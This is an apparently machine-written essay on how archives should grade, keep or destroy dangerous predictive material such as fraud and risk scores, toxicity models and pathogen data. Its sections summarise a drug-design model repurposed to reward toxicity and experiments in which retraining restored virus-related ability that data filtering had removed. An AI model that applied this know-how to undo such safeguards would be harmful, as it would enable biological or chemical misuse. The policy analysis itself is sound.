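# Keeping dangerous predictive knowledge in restricted archives without using it

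## What it means to keep dangerous predictive knowledge without using it

Predictive knowledge is any model, dataset, list of scores or set of results that can be used to predict what will work, what will happen or who will do something. Weather services and hospitals depend on it, and most of it endangers nobody. But some of it lets its holder find a new poison or identify the residents of a town who are likely to cause trouble for the mayor. When an institution stops using such material, the files may be the only proof of what it did with them. Destroying them would remove that proof, but leaving them on a server would let the next holder use them again.

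A restricted archive is meant to avoid both outcomes. It is a long-term collection whose rules limit who may see the material and for what purpose. The custodian, the body that holds the material and is responsible for its safety, has to keep the files readable for a court or a historian while preventing anyone from using them as their makers did.

The danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition deliberately excludes false information, which matters little for a model of toxic molecules but more for scores about people. A fraud score can lead officials to investigate someone who never cheated, because the harm comes from their trust in the score, whether or not it is right. Some of this material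 is therefore only loosely "knowledge", and a custodian cannot assume a model is safe because it is inaccurate.

### Predicting harm and predicting people

Some predictive knowledge can help people cause harm, such as knowing which design would be toxic or which weapon would work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, describes a group that took a generative model that normally proposes medicines and penalises predicted toxicity, and changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours the model produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. The group made none of them and withheld the operational detail. According to the review, the episode showed how easily someone can repurpose a drug-design tool to design toxic molecules, but the toxicity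 of the particular structures remains untested. Locking the results in an archive therefore achieves little if people can still get the ordinary model that produced them.

Campbell, Herington and White (2026) point out in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* that an attacker with such a prediction must still obtain materials, manufacture the compound and deploy it, and that each step takes expertise or resources.

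Predictions about people take fewer steps to use, since a name and an address are often enough to act on. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analyzed a model that Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 to rank its welfare recipients, some 30,000 people, by fraud risk. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked in an average year, sometimes with home visits at which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Chicago's police scored everyone they had arrested at least once in four years on the likelihood of shooting someone or being shot, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores.

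Predicting whether a protest will happen is a different task from predicting who will join it, even when both predictions use the same data. *Twitter Reveals* (2018) is about forecasting protests as events, and the harm from error that it discusses is public alarm over a demonstration that never takes place. *Psycho-Demographic Analysis of the Facebook Rainbow Campaign* (2016) used about 800,000 detailed Facebook profiles to predict which users would join a campaign for marriage equality, and found that the pages users had "liked" were the best predictor. Once the date of an event has passed, a forecast of it loses most of its value, but a ranking of people remains as a list of names.

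Such lists become outdated, but this gives people limited protection because police may keep using them. Chicago's scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019, yet the police continued to use and share them. A prediction about a molecule, by contrast, will be as accurate in fifty years as it is today.

Weapon plans don't fit neatly into either kind. A blueprint doesn't rank people or compute anything, and it is predictive only in that someone who follows it can expect the device to work. Bostrom would call it a data hazard, meaning that the specific data create a risk if they spread, whereas with an idea hazard the general idea is enough. The UN's archive on Iraq's weapons programmes and the Swiss nuclear smuggling files consist largely of this kind of technical know-how. Whoever holds a predictive model can still learn from how these papers were handled, because their custodians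 faced the same dilemma. They had to prevent anyone from using the papers to build a weapon, but the papers were also a record of who had done what.

### Evidence and the working system

Evidence is the part of a holding that shows what people knew, decided and did, and who they were. The working system is the set of parts that together produce new predictions or let people act on old ones. The two are often in different files. For example, the minutes of the meeting that approved a model are evidence, but they can't be used to make predictions.

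Rotterdam gave journalists its system's source code, performance evaluations and, after long negotiations, the trained model file. The city refused to share the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead, but the charts' source code contained real rows of data, without names or postcodes, which the city had not meant to disclose. The journalists then had everything they needed to run the system. To test whether gender alone changed a score, they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both.

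That test required a model that still runs, because a memorandum could not show how the model treated one woman compared with an otherwise identical man. A written record is enough for other findings, such as the city's own evaluation, which had already shown that the model found fraud only 50 percent more accurately than random selection would. But the file that Braun and colleagues needed as evidence is also the file that a less scrupulous holder would need to score people again. Even with the complete system, they could not say whether the higher scores matched higher rates of fraud, because they had no records of who had actually committed fraud in each group. An archive that keeps the model but discards the results of the investigations could not answer that question either.

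A plain list can play both parts too, as the Dutch tax authority's fraud register did.

### The choices open to a holder

A holder who no longer trusts a predictive system, or has lost the right to run it, can do five things with what is left.

- Publish it. Outsiders can then check everything, and nobody can take the material back.
- Go on using it, perhaps for something else. This choice rarely looks like one. Rotterdam first put its model "on hold" while it worked on an update, which is a pause in use and leaves every part in place.
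- Archive it under restriction. This preserves the proof at the price of guarding it for decades, and it has a side effect that Bostrom describes: an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having.
- Hand it to another custodian, as Microsoft's researchers did with the restricted data behind their study of AI-designed toxins, which, as Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains, an outside biosecurity organisation now administers. This helps when the original holder is the party with a motive to misuse the material or to lose it.
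- Destroy it. The danger ends only if no copies survive elsewhere, and the proof ends with it.

In practice, holders mix these approaches, not always knowingly. Chicago ended its programme in November 2019. The inspector general advised the police to remove the scores from their databases and make sure that outside agencies could no longer see them, which amounts to destroying the working copies. None of the five recommended steps provides for a sealed copy. A de-identified version of the list was already public because the *Chicago Sun-Times* had fought for it under freedom-of-information law (Upturn, 2017). The City of Chicago still makes it available as the *Strategic Subject List*, with a note that the city retains it "for historical reference". A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model. The police had still not received it in August 2019, when they announced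 the shutdown to the inspector general, so they had no model of their own to keep or destroy.

Publishing the list was useful because it let Upturn find that 287,404 of the 398,684 people on it had scores above 250, the level that police said brought closer scrutiny. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a short list of exceptional risks. But the published table also pairs each person's attributes with the resulting score, so a competent analyst could probably use it as training data to build a rough working version of the original formula.

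### What "without using it" can mean

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) argue that a trained model is a risk simply because it exists, and that the risk grows as public control over its possible uses shrinks. Their example is a hospital model that detects psychiatric illness from recordings of patients' voices. Nobody at the hospital intends harm, yet an insurer could acquire the model and run it on callers to its hotline. They add that such reuse can come years later, through a merger or a sale. Their argument is about power and doesn't measure the risk, but it explains why the statement "we no longer use it" offers little assurance. That statement can describe at least four different conditions.

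The weakest of these is that the holder has switched the system off. Switching off a server doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it. A thief who copies the file has a working model, and the owner may never notice because the original is still there. Rotterdam had already stopped using its model when it agreed to hand it over in autumn 2022, and the model produced scores again as soon as the journalists fed it data. It can also be hard to establish when a system was switched off. Braun and colleagues report that the city put the model on hold in mid-2021, while the Municipality of Rotterdam states in the Dutch algorithm register that it has not used the model since the beginning of 2022. Both can be true, but they leave it unclear whether the model was still in use when someone came under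 investigation in autumn 2021.

For a list of scores, "switched off" has no meaning at all. Anyone who can read can use it.

Taking the material off the network prevents remote theft, but it doesn't stop an employee with a portable drive or recover copies that left earlier. Chicago's experience suggests that holders often don't know about those copies. Senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the county sheriff had access by written agreement, and the mayor's office and the prosecutors received some scores by email or in case records. From March 2015, officers had also written scores into arrest reports, where other agencies could read them.

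Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, which protects the files if a drive is stolen. But preserving the files and restricting access to them then both depend on the key. If the custodian loses it, the evidence is permanently lost, and a government that can demand the key can get the model.

The most ambitious condition is to remove from the archive a part that the archived system needs to run. Chicago's system was divided this way by design. The institute calculated scores on data without names, and the police then matched the results to individuals. The scores and the names would have been of little use separately, but the police department had everything it needed to rejoin them and routinely did so. The missing part must also be something a thief cannot replace. Rotterdam's model runs in R, a common programming language, so withholding the city's own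 code would have stopped few people. Withholding the weights but leaving the training data and the code together would have stopped almost nobody, because anyone with both could train the weights again.

Leaving out the most dangerous records protects less than it seems to, for a related reason. Campbell and colleagues found that models trained without the sensitive part of a dataset could still extrapolate into it. They propose adding random noise to the sensitive entries instead, so that predictions there become unreliable while the rest stay accurate. They tested this on synthetic data and on a harmless chemical property, and they intend it for use against attackers with low or moderate resources, not states. It may well make data safer to share, but it is a poor way to preserve evidence because the noised file is no longer the one the holder used.

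### An invented city

In an invented example, a city has withdrawn a model that predicted which of its 400,000 residents would organise protests. The city still holds six things, each of which can serve as both proof and a tool.

| What the city holds | What it can prove | What a later holder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training table | Which facts the city gathered, and whom it treated as a past organiser | Train a new model, or simply read off the past organisers |
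| Model weights | How the model turned those facts into a score | Score today's residents, given the code and fresh data |
| Code | What the designers chose to measure, and what they tested | Rebuild the system for another purpose |
| List of scores | That the city scored a particular person, and how high | Pick people out at once, without a computer |
| Log of who looked up whom | Which official took an interest in which resident, and when | Learn whom earlier officials thought worth watching |
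| Letters sent to residents | What the city told people, and when | Find the people whom the city once approached |

The last two rows both contain names, although they look like pure evidence. The log is also the item a real city is most likely to lack. Chicago let all its sworn officers see the scores and did not monitor who looked at them.

The technology is real. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) described a "Police Cloud" designed to track and predict the activities of activists and dissidents. An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) examined Chinese policing systems that mine calls, payments, and water and power use, and that allow police to detain people for crimes they have not committed. The advocacy group HRIC (2026) reports that a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, is developing tools to estimate a person's "political risk" before any public act. In *China's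 Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson (2026) argues that the scale has changed, since data that once took large teams of analysts to interpret can now be used to profile individuals in bulk. Part of this rests on leaked company documents, which are better evidence of what the sellers promise than of how well the predictions work, though city officials may act on the predictions even if they are inaccurate.

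Suppose a resident of the invented city once received a letter and now asks whether the model flagged her and who looked her up. Answering her requires one line of the list, a few lines of the log and a copy of the letter. If her lawyer then claims that the model penalized everyone from her district, testing the claim requires the weights, the code and the training table, which together make up the working system. Some years later, a new city government expecting unrest asks for the two hundred highest scores. Meeting that request requires only the list, which was also needed to answer the resident.

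## Classifying how dangerous a holding is

The invented city's list of scores needs stricter rules than most of the city's other holdings. How strict the rules should be depends on how dangerous each item is, so a custodian has to assess the danger before deciding where to keep an item or who may read it. Two schemes help with this assessment. Bostrom's typology lists the ways true information causes harm. The Biosecurity Data Levels, which researchers proposed in 2026 for data on viruses, sort data into numbered levels and attach controls to each. Neither scheme was designed for archives, so both need some adapting.

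### Bostrom's typology as a checklist

Bostrom sorts hazards by how the information travels and by what harm it does. He names six modes of transfer: data, idea, attention, template, signalling and evocation.

An archivist can lock up a data hazard, such as a blueprint, and usually still publish a description of it. With an idea hazard, the description itself reveals the dangerous idea. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try to replicate it. An archivist should therefore check the summary of a file as strictly as the file itself, because a line in a public finding aid reporting that a certain method worked may be most of what a rival needs.

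An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent way of doing harm, even if the facts are already public, because the pointer saves an adversary from searching through the many alternatives. An archive may therefore need to restrict the catalogue entry itself. The public version could give the dates, the office that created the files and the number of boxes. A thief could also use the custodian's register of grades to decide where to start, so the register should be graded at least as high as the most dangerous holding it lists.

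Template hazards come from examples that people copy, including processes and ways of organising. A surveillance unit's staffing plan and procurement contracts contain no predictions, but another government could use them to set up its own unit. Archivists tend to treat such papers as routine administration, but they should read the whole set before releasing any of it.

A signalling hazard arises when an action reveals something about the person who takes it. Bostrom's example is a scholar who avoids a subject because working on it would look flaky. Readers may avoid an archive on poisons or dissidents for similar reasons, so the custodian should record readers' names but keep them confidential. The custodian should also word all refusals alike, because if the dangerous boxes have their own wording, anyone who sends enough requests can work out which boxes those are.

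An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented, since a vivid account can affect people in ways that dry prose does not. An archive can easily remedy this by first describing photographs or recordings in plain words, then letting readers decide whether they need the originals.

Bostrom also lists more than twenty kinds of hazard by effect, five of which concern an archive.

- Enemy hazard: information makes an enemy stronger. The archivist should write down who the enemy is before grading anything. For a weapon design it may be a smuggler, and for a list of dissidents it may be the government that pays the archivist.
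- Information infrastructure misuse hazard: a system works exactly as intended and serves a harmful purpose. Bostrom's example is a database that a trustworthy government builds and a later one inherits. The grade should therefore reflect what a worse successor could do.
- Knowing-too-much hazard: people become targets because of what they know. Two doctors declined to sign a false certificate of how Stalin's wife had died, and a court later condemned them to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. Few staff should read the contents, and the archive shouldn't publish their names.
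- Embarrassment hazard: disclosure causes distress or damages a reputation. The archivist should count this harm for the people in the files, but not for the institution that made them.
- Information-burying hazard: irrelevant material makes relevant material harder to find, as when lawyers hide an incriminating document under masses of paper. The archivist should mark the few records that prove what happened, so that a court can find them decades later.

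Bostrom observes that partial information is sometimes the danger, and that the best remedy is then to provide more information rather than keep it secret. Rotterdam's fraud scores, for example, look authoritative alone but much less so beside the city's own unfavorable evaluation of them. Whoever keeps a list of scores should keep the accuracy evaluation with it and never release the list alone.

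### The Biosecurity Data Levels

An archivist can use the typology to identify dangerous holdings, but not to rank them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking for one field, data that could train AI models to design or improve dangerous viruses. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for this approach in the journal *Science*. Both papers build on a statement that more than 100 researchers endorsed after a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

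There are five levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The names echo the safety levels of laboratories, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | What puts data there | Condition of access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not named below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None | Monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | A model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Logs of use, alerts for unusual behaviour, limits on the rate of downloading |
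| BDL-2 | A model could learn traits such as host range or evasion of detection, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | The above, plus hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| BDL-3 | A model could learn how viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the use | The above, plus a secure research environment and decoy records |
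| BDL-4 | A model could learn what makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance | The above, plus facial recognition and a recorded history of the data |

In a secure research environment, approved researchers send their code to the data instead of receiving a copy, and they may take out only results that a reviewer has checked. For the most hazardous material, Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from taking out the weights of any model they train there.

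Data rank higher on the scale the more they describe what a virus does rather than what it looks like. The reason given in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* is that a shortage of such functional data is one of the things that currently limit the models. The levels therefore depend on what a recipient could do with the data, and that principle applies to an archive better than the particular categories do.

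Some controls that suit a live research database do not suit an archive. One is the decoy record, a false entry that reveals an intruder who opens it. In a collection that a court may one day rely on, a false entry is a serious defect, so an archive that wants such an alarm should keep the decoys outside the evidence.

The proposal covers only newly created data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues for this limit because trying to remove data that are already public is likely to be futile and could harm the research and public health systems that rely on them. Yassif adds that most of the data needed to train future models don't exist yet. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says that nobody can recall such data once they reach the open web.

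The proposal leaves out existing data because they are public, and their age matters little, so it can still apply to an archive, which consists almost entirely of old material. A forty-year-old file with no copies elsewhere is still worth restricting. A custodian should therefore find out early whether an item is already public. Chicago's list of scores is, so locking up another copy of the same de-identified table would protect nobody. Bostrom's attention hazard still applies to public material, though, so a custodian needn't advertise it.

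### An experiment in giving back withheld data

The levels assume that withholding data from a model keeps it less capable. Bloomfield and colleagues cite several results in support, including an experiment by some of the same researchers. That experiment, reported in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), used Evo 2, a model that learns patterns in genetic sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people and other complex organisms out of its training data before publishing the weights.

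The team collected 122 genomes of harmful human viruses, trained the model further on 110 of them and kept 12 back for testing. As a control, they trained a second copy on viruses that infect only bacteria, because extra training on any viruses might have helped a little.

On the 12 unseen genomes, the model's typical prediction error fell from 3.83 to 3.55 after retraining on harmful viruses. The control copy scored 3.73, and the difference between the two retrained copies was not statistically significant. A second test measured how well the models could predict which changes to an unseen virus would have a particular worrying effect, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 a perfect score. The original model and the control did no better than guessing, the copy trained on harmful viruses reached 0.59, and an existing tool built for that one task reached 0.8.

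The effect is modest. The retrained model regained some ability but remained much worse than an existing tool, and the team tested only prediction, not the design of new sequences. They also could not say how well Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had never withheld the data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a different family of models trained with and without the viral data. Further training on the missing data restored almost all the lost performance at modest cost.

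Together these results are good evidence that the data matter, since the models regained ability once they had the data. They give less support to the levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. Black and colleagues used viral sequences that anyone can obtain, and the proposal does not restrict existing data of this kind. The levels could limit what future models learn from new functional data, but they would not have prevented this experiment.

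As with Rotterdam's code, withholding a part achieves little if others can replace it. Black and colleagues still removed some details of the method from their paper, and they share the code only on reasonable request.

### Where grading goes wrong

Bostrom says he does not try to determine how common or serious the harms in his typology are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. An archivist who finds four kinds of hazard in one box and one in another therefore can't tell from that count which box is more dangerous.

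The Biosecurity Data Levels rank data according to expert expectations, which Bloomfield and colleagues call hypotheses for further testing. The researchers also concede that some models predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If that approach generalises, data at the lower levels will matter more than their ranking implies. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt withholding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Maiwald and colleagues found that withholding data reduced models' ability, but most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. A level that treats all families alike may therefore restrict a lot of data for little gain.

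The levels are also vaguely worded. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that existing American rules ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which is too vague for people to apply consistently. Yet their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They propose that an independent board translate the levels into objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. The US government's new policy on high-risk research takes the opposite approach, using potential consequences instead of a limited list of pathogens, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. A test of consequences covers cases nobody foresaw when writing a list, but the result depends on who does the judging. A list is easier to apply, so an archive with a small staff is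 probably better off with one, plus a duty to refer anything odd to an expert.

Grading each item separately understates the risk of using them together. Black and colleagues call this the "daisy-chain" problem, because the output of one tool can become the input of another. *From capability uplift to capability governance* likewise recommends looking at the capabilities that emerge when data, models and other components are combined. The Biosecurity Data Levels address this only in minor ways, for instance through software that flags a user who combines datasets in an unusual way.

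Requests can add up in the same way. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a RAND report, describes actors who look harmless to each supplier they approach, although their behaviour across all the suppliers would form a pattern. Someone could ask one archive for the code and another for the data, and neither custodian would notice unless they compared requests.

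Grades also go out of date. In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that no available AI tool could design a novel virus, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. By October 2026, RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) had described an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria and not people. The skill needed for misuse is changing too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that withholding data slows adversaries down without blocking them, and that AI language models now help people undo such safeguards. A file that was safe in 1995 because only a specialist could use it may need a higher grade today.

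Jassi Pannu, an author of both papers on the levels, accepts the point about forecasting. "We're constantly surprised," she told Axios about AI capabilities, in an interview quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). To deal with this, her group proposes that the board revise the rules regularly. That is sensible, but the institution must still have the money and expertise to do it in thirty years.

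A grade may also need to be lowered quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, and that vaccine makers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The levels might have restricted much of the early research on how the virus enters cells. Bloomfield and colleagues allow restrictions to be lifted during an outbreak, but the objection is that an expert panel would have had to recognise the emergency before anyone knew its scale. An archive of an old chemical weapons programme would face a similar problem if one of its compounds turned up in a hospital patient. The doctors couldn't wait for a committee that meets twice a year, so someone should have the authority to release the relevant pages that day.

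### Why holders grade too high

Over-classification means giving material a higher grade than its danger justifies. Officials can easily do this in good faith, because they may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but rarely face consequences for withholding something harmless.

Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders. The problem is worse in an archive of wrongdoing, where the evidence may incriminate the holder. The holder can then describe its own embarrassment as a public danger, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the file.

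Bostrom also cites a study that gives a better reason for closure. It found that publishing detailed transcripts of US Federal Reserve meetings seemed to stifle dissent and reduce the quality of debate. Officials who expect early publication may also write less down, leaving less for the archive to preserve. This is a reason to delay release, but not to classify the minutes as dangerous.

Bloomfield and colleagues want classification to rest on narrow definitions applied by a neutral body, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal to an independent tribunal. They cite the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data. Scientists have complained that some of the refusals seemed arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research. An archive can adopt most of these safeguards easily. The person who sets a grade should write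 down the specific harm it is meant to prevent, and somebody outside the institution should be able to overrule the grade.

Holders can also face pressure towards openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), discussing the Nuclear Threat Initiative's separate framework for biological AI tools, notes that universities reward researchers for releasing code and models openly and give little credit for controlled access. A laboratory that grades its own model therefore has a reason to understate its danger. Whether the pressure favours secrecy or openness, the holder has an interest in the grade, so it shouldn't have the final say.

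Grading too much material as highly dangerous also weakens the protection of the material that is. If every box carries the top grade, staff will start making exceptions to get their work done, and the few dangerous boxes will look like all the others. Having fewer grades may help. The UN uses only two for its sensitive records.

### Grading the invented city's files

The Biosecurity Data Levels don't cover lists of protesters, but their central test, what a recipient could do with the data, applies to those lists too. In the city, the most likely misuser is a later city government, which already has names, addresses and up-to-date records on every resident. The grades below measure how much each item would add to what that government already has.

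- Grade 0: nothing of use.
- Grade 1: it could rebuild the system, after gathering data on past protests and training a new model.
- Grade 2: it could find some people whom earlier officials had noticed, without a clear reason.
- Grade 3: it could score today's residents, using data it already holds.
- Grade 4: it could pick out supposed organisers at once.

| Item | Main kinds of hazard | Grade | Reason |
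|---|---|---|---|
| Training table | Data | 4 | It labels past organisers, and anyone can read the labels |
| Model weights | Infrastructure misuse | 3 | The city has fresh data, and a competent programmer could probably replace missing code |
| Code | Idea, template | 1 | It points to nobody, but it shows another city what to measure |
| List of scores | Data, enemy | 4 | It ranks every resident, and using it takes no skill |
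| Log of lookups | Attention, embarrassment | 2 | It shows whom officials looked up, but some may have been curious or mistaken |
| Letters to residents | Data, embarrassment | 2 | They give names and addresses, but a vague letter doesn't say why the city wrote |

Some of these grades are debatable. The weights might deserve only a 1 if the thief is an outsider with no data on residents. A letter that openly accuses its recipient of organising a protest is a 4, so someone has to read the letters before grading them. A blank copy of the standard letter is a 0, and the city could publish it.

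The log is the holding most likely to be over-classified. It would embarrass any official who looked up a neighbour or a former spouse, and those officials may well argue that it is too sensitive for anyone to see. Its grade of 2 is based only on the danger to residents.

A set of items can deserve a higher grade than any item in it. The six items together are a 4 because two of them, the training table and the list of scores, are graded 4. If the city destroyed those two, the highest remaining grade would be 3. But a new government could run the weights and code on its current records and produce a new list of scores for all 400,000 residents, probably within days, so the remaining items together would still be a 4. Destroying the weights instead would achieve even less, because the city could train them again.

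Removing names from the list doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the city replaces each name with a number and regrades the list as a 1. If the log records that an official opened number 20417 on a Monday, and the city sent only one letter that Tuesday, the letter probably identifies number 20417. The log and the letters are each graded 2, but together they can identify everyone on the list the city wrote to. The city can't simply discard one of them to lower the grade, because a resident would need both to prove that an official looked her up and then contacted her.

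## Deciding whether to keep it or destroy it

The invented city's grades measure only the harm each item could do. To decide whether to keep or destroy an item, the custodian also has to estimate what it can still prove, for how long, and how likely it is to leak in the meantime.

### Reasons for keeping

The most concrete reason to keep the files is that they may be needed at a trial. Prosecutors may need them to show what officials did, and the officials may need them for their defence. An official accused of spying on a neighbour could use the log of lookups to show that he never opened her record. Destroying files while a case is pending can be a crime, so the city's lawyers should look for open and foreseeable claims before anyone deletes anything. The Swiss government faced this question with its files on nuclear smuggling. This reason no longer applies once a trial is impossible because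 the suspects have died or the time limit for claims has passed. It is also weak where a harmless record, such as the minutes of a meeting, proves the same point.

Victims have a right to know, whether or not there is a trial. This right, which their families and society as a whole share, comes from a set of principles on combating impunity, meaning that people who commit serious abuses never have to answer for them. The French judge Louis Joinet drafted the principles for the United Nations in 1997, and Orentlicher (2005) revised them in *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights*. The revision takes in newer court decisions and state practice, according to Orentlicher's *Report of the independent expert to update the Set of Principles* (2005).

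Two of the principles deal directly with archives. Principle 5, as quoted in a report to the UN Human Rights Council, requires states to "ensure the preservation of, and access to, archives" about violations of human rights and humanitarian law. For example, the report says, families use such archives to look for missing relatives, and people convicted on political grounds use them to try to clear their names. Principle 14, as reproduced by the Asian human rights organisation AJAR, calls for penalties to prevent "any removal, destruction, concealment or falsification of archives", especially when the purpose is to protect perpetrators. United Nations guidance extends the duty to the records that truth commissions and similar bodies leave when they finish their work.

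The principles are not a treaty, and the duty to preserve archives falls on states, so a private company can ignore them more easily than a government can. They also cover violations of human rights, which would probably include police using a secret list to harass protesters but might not include a badly designed model for parking fines. Principle 14 makes no exception for records that are dangerous in themselves, so read literally, it would protect a working weapon design in the file of an abuse. But the right is to know what happened, and a victim can often learn that without anyone keeping the design in usable form.

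Victims can also disagree. One resident of the city may want her score preserved so that she can sue, while her neighbour wants every trace of his erased. Because the right to know is partly collective, neither can decide for everyone. Ciorciari (2016), in *Archiving Memory After Mass Atrocities*, argues that people who document atrocities should follow sound archival methods and apply openly stated rules as fairly as possible. This is good advice here too, because people may suspect a custodian who decides case by case of protecting somebody.

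Files can also show why a system failed. In twenty years, an auditor may have a question about the city's model that nobody has thought of yet, and may need the model itself to answer it. This reason for keeping the files is weaker if researchers have already tested the system thoroughly and published the results, and it doesn't apply if the archive's rules never give auditors access.

Defenders sometimes need the same material as attackers. Chemists, for example, could use a list of predicted toxins to check whether their detectors would recognise them. The case for keeping the list depends on whether they could do this work with something safer. The argument hardly applies to the city's list of scores, which could protect residents only if someone used it to warn them that they were on it.

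The last reason is that destruction can't be undone, whereas a city that keeps its files for now can still destroy them next year. This is a good argument for waiting when important information is on its way, such as the outcome of an investigation. But a leak can't be undone either, so irreversibility alone isn't enough to decide the question. The city may also lose the chance to destroy the files later, because the government it was worried about may take office next year.

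### Reasons for destroying

A trustworthy custodian may have an untrustworthy successor. The standard example is Bostrom's database that a worse government inherits, and no rule written now can reliably bind a later government that is willing to break it. This worry matters less when the successor could easily rebuild the material from its own records, because destroying the archive would then deprive it of little.

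Successors can also be better than the people who made the files. In Paraguay, one of the countries Ciorciari discusses, investigators found the secret police's files on its opponents in 1992, after the dictatorship had fallen, and the files became evidence against the people who had compiled them. Burning them in the 1980s to protect the opponents would also have protected the police. The opponents might still reasonably have wanted the files burned, since they couldn't know when the dictatorship would end.

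The cost of storage depends on the material. A dangerous virus needs a laboratory with the highest level of containment, while paper needs a dry building. The weights of an AI model fit on a few drives, so the cost is mostly in guarding them and maintaining machines and software that can read them. Cost is therefore a poor reason to destroy most digital holdings. An institution that can't afford guards has a stronger reason, because its files become less safe every year it keeps them.

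Sometimes the holder has no right to the material. European data protection law requires organisations to erase personal data that they no longer have a lawful reason to hold, with exceptions for legal claims and for archives in the public interest. A holder whose possession is unlawful may therefore be able to hand the files to a court or a national archive instead of destroying them, but only if the new custodian has the legal power to accept them.

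### How the chance of a leak adds up

A small yearly risk becomes a large one if a custodian runs it for long enough. Let p be the chance that the material leaks in any one year and T the number of years. The chance of getting through one year without a leak is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. So:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^T

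| Assumed chance of a leak per year | Over 30 years | Over 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 26% |
| 2% | 45% | 70% |

The yearly rates are assumptions. A custodian can't simply measure its own rate, because a thief who copies a file may leave no trace. An archive with no known leak in ten years could still have any rate in the table.

The formula also assumes that every year is equally risky and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. Real archives are more likely to have long quiet periods and a few bad years. Suppose the annual rate is 0.1 percent for 59 years, and a coup raises it to 20 percent in the remaining year. The chance of at least one leak over the 60 years is about 25 percent, almost as high as with a steady 0.5 percent a year. A custodian who wants to reduce the total risk should therefore focus less on ordinary years and more on what happens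 to the files when a government falls.

Evidence usually becomes less useful with age, because witnesses die and claims expire. Suppose that the invented city's files would enable 40 residents to prove in the first year that the city had wronged them, and that this number halves every ten years. Suppose also that a leak would cause 2,000 residents to be dismissed or detained. At a yearly leak rate of 0.5 percent, the expected harm from keeping the files for one more year is 0.5 percent of 2,000, or 10 residents.

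In the first year, the files help 40 residents against an expected harm of 10, so the city should keep them. After 20 years they help only 10 residents a year, and from then on their expected harm exceeds their benefit. The city should destroy them at that point even if they have never leaked, because 20 years without a leak don't make one less likely the next year. The chance of a leak at some point in those 20 years is almost 10 percent.

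More generally, if the files would help V residents in the first year and a leak would harm H residents, the time to keep them is

years = 10 × log₂(V ÷ (p × H))

where the 10 is the number of years in which the value of the evidence halves. A result of zero or less means that the city should destroy the files now. With V at 40, the answer changes as follows.

| Assumed chance of a leak per year | Leak harms 200 | Leak harms 2,000 | Leak harms 20,000 |
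|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Keep 76 years | Keep 43 years | Keep 10 years |
| 0.5% | Keep 53 years | Keep 20 years | Destroy now |
| 2% | Keep 33 years | Destroy now | Destroy now |

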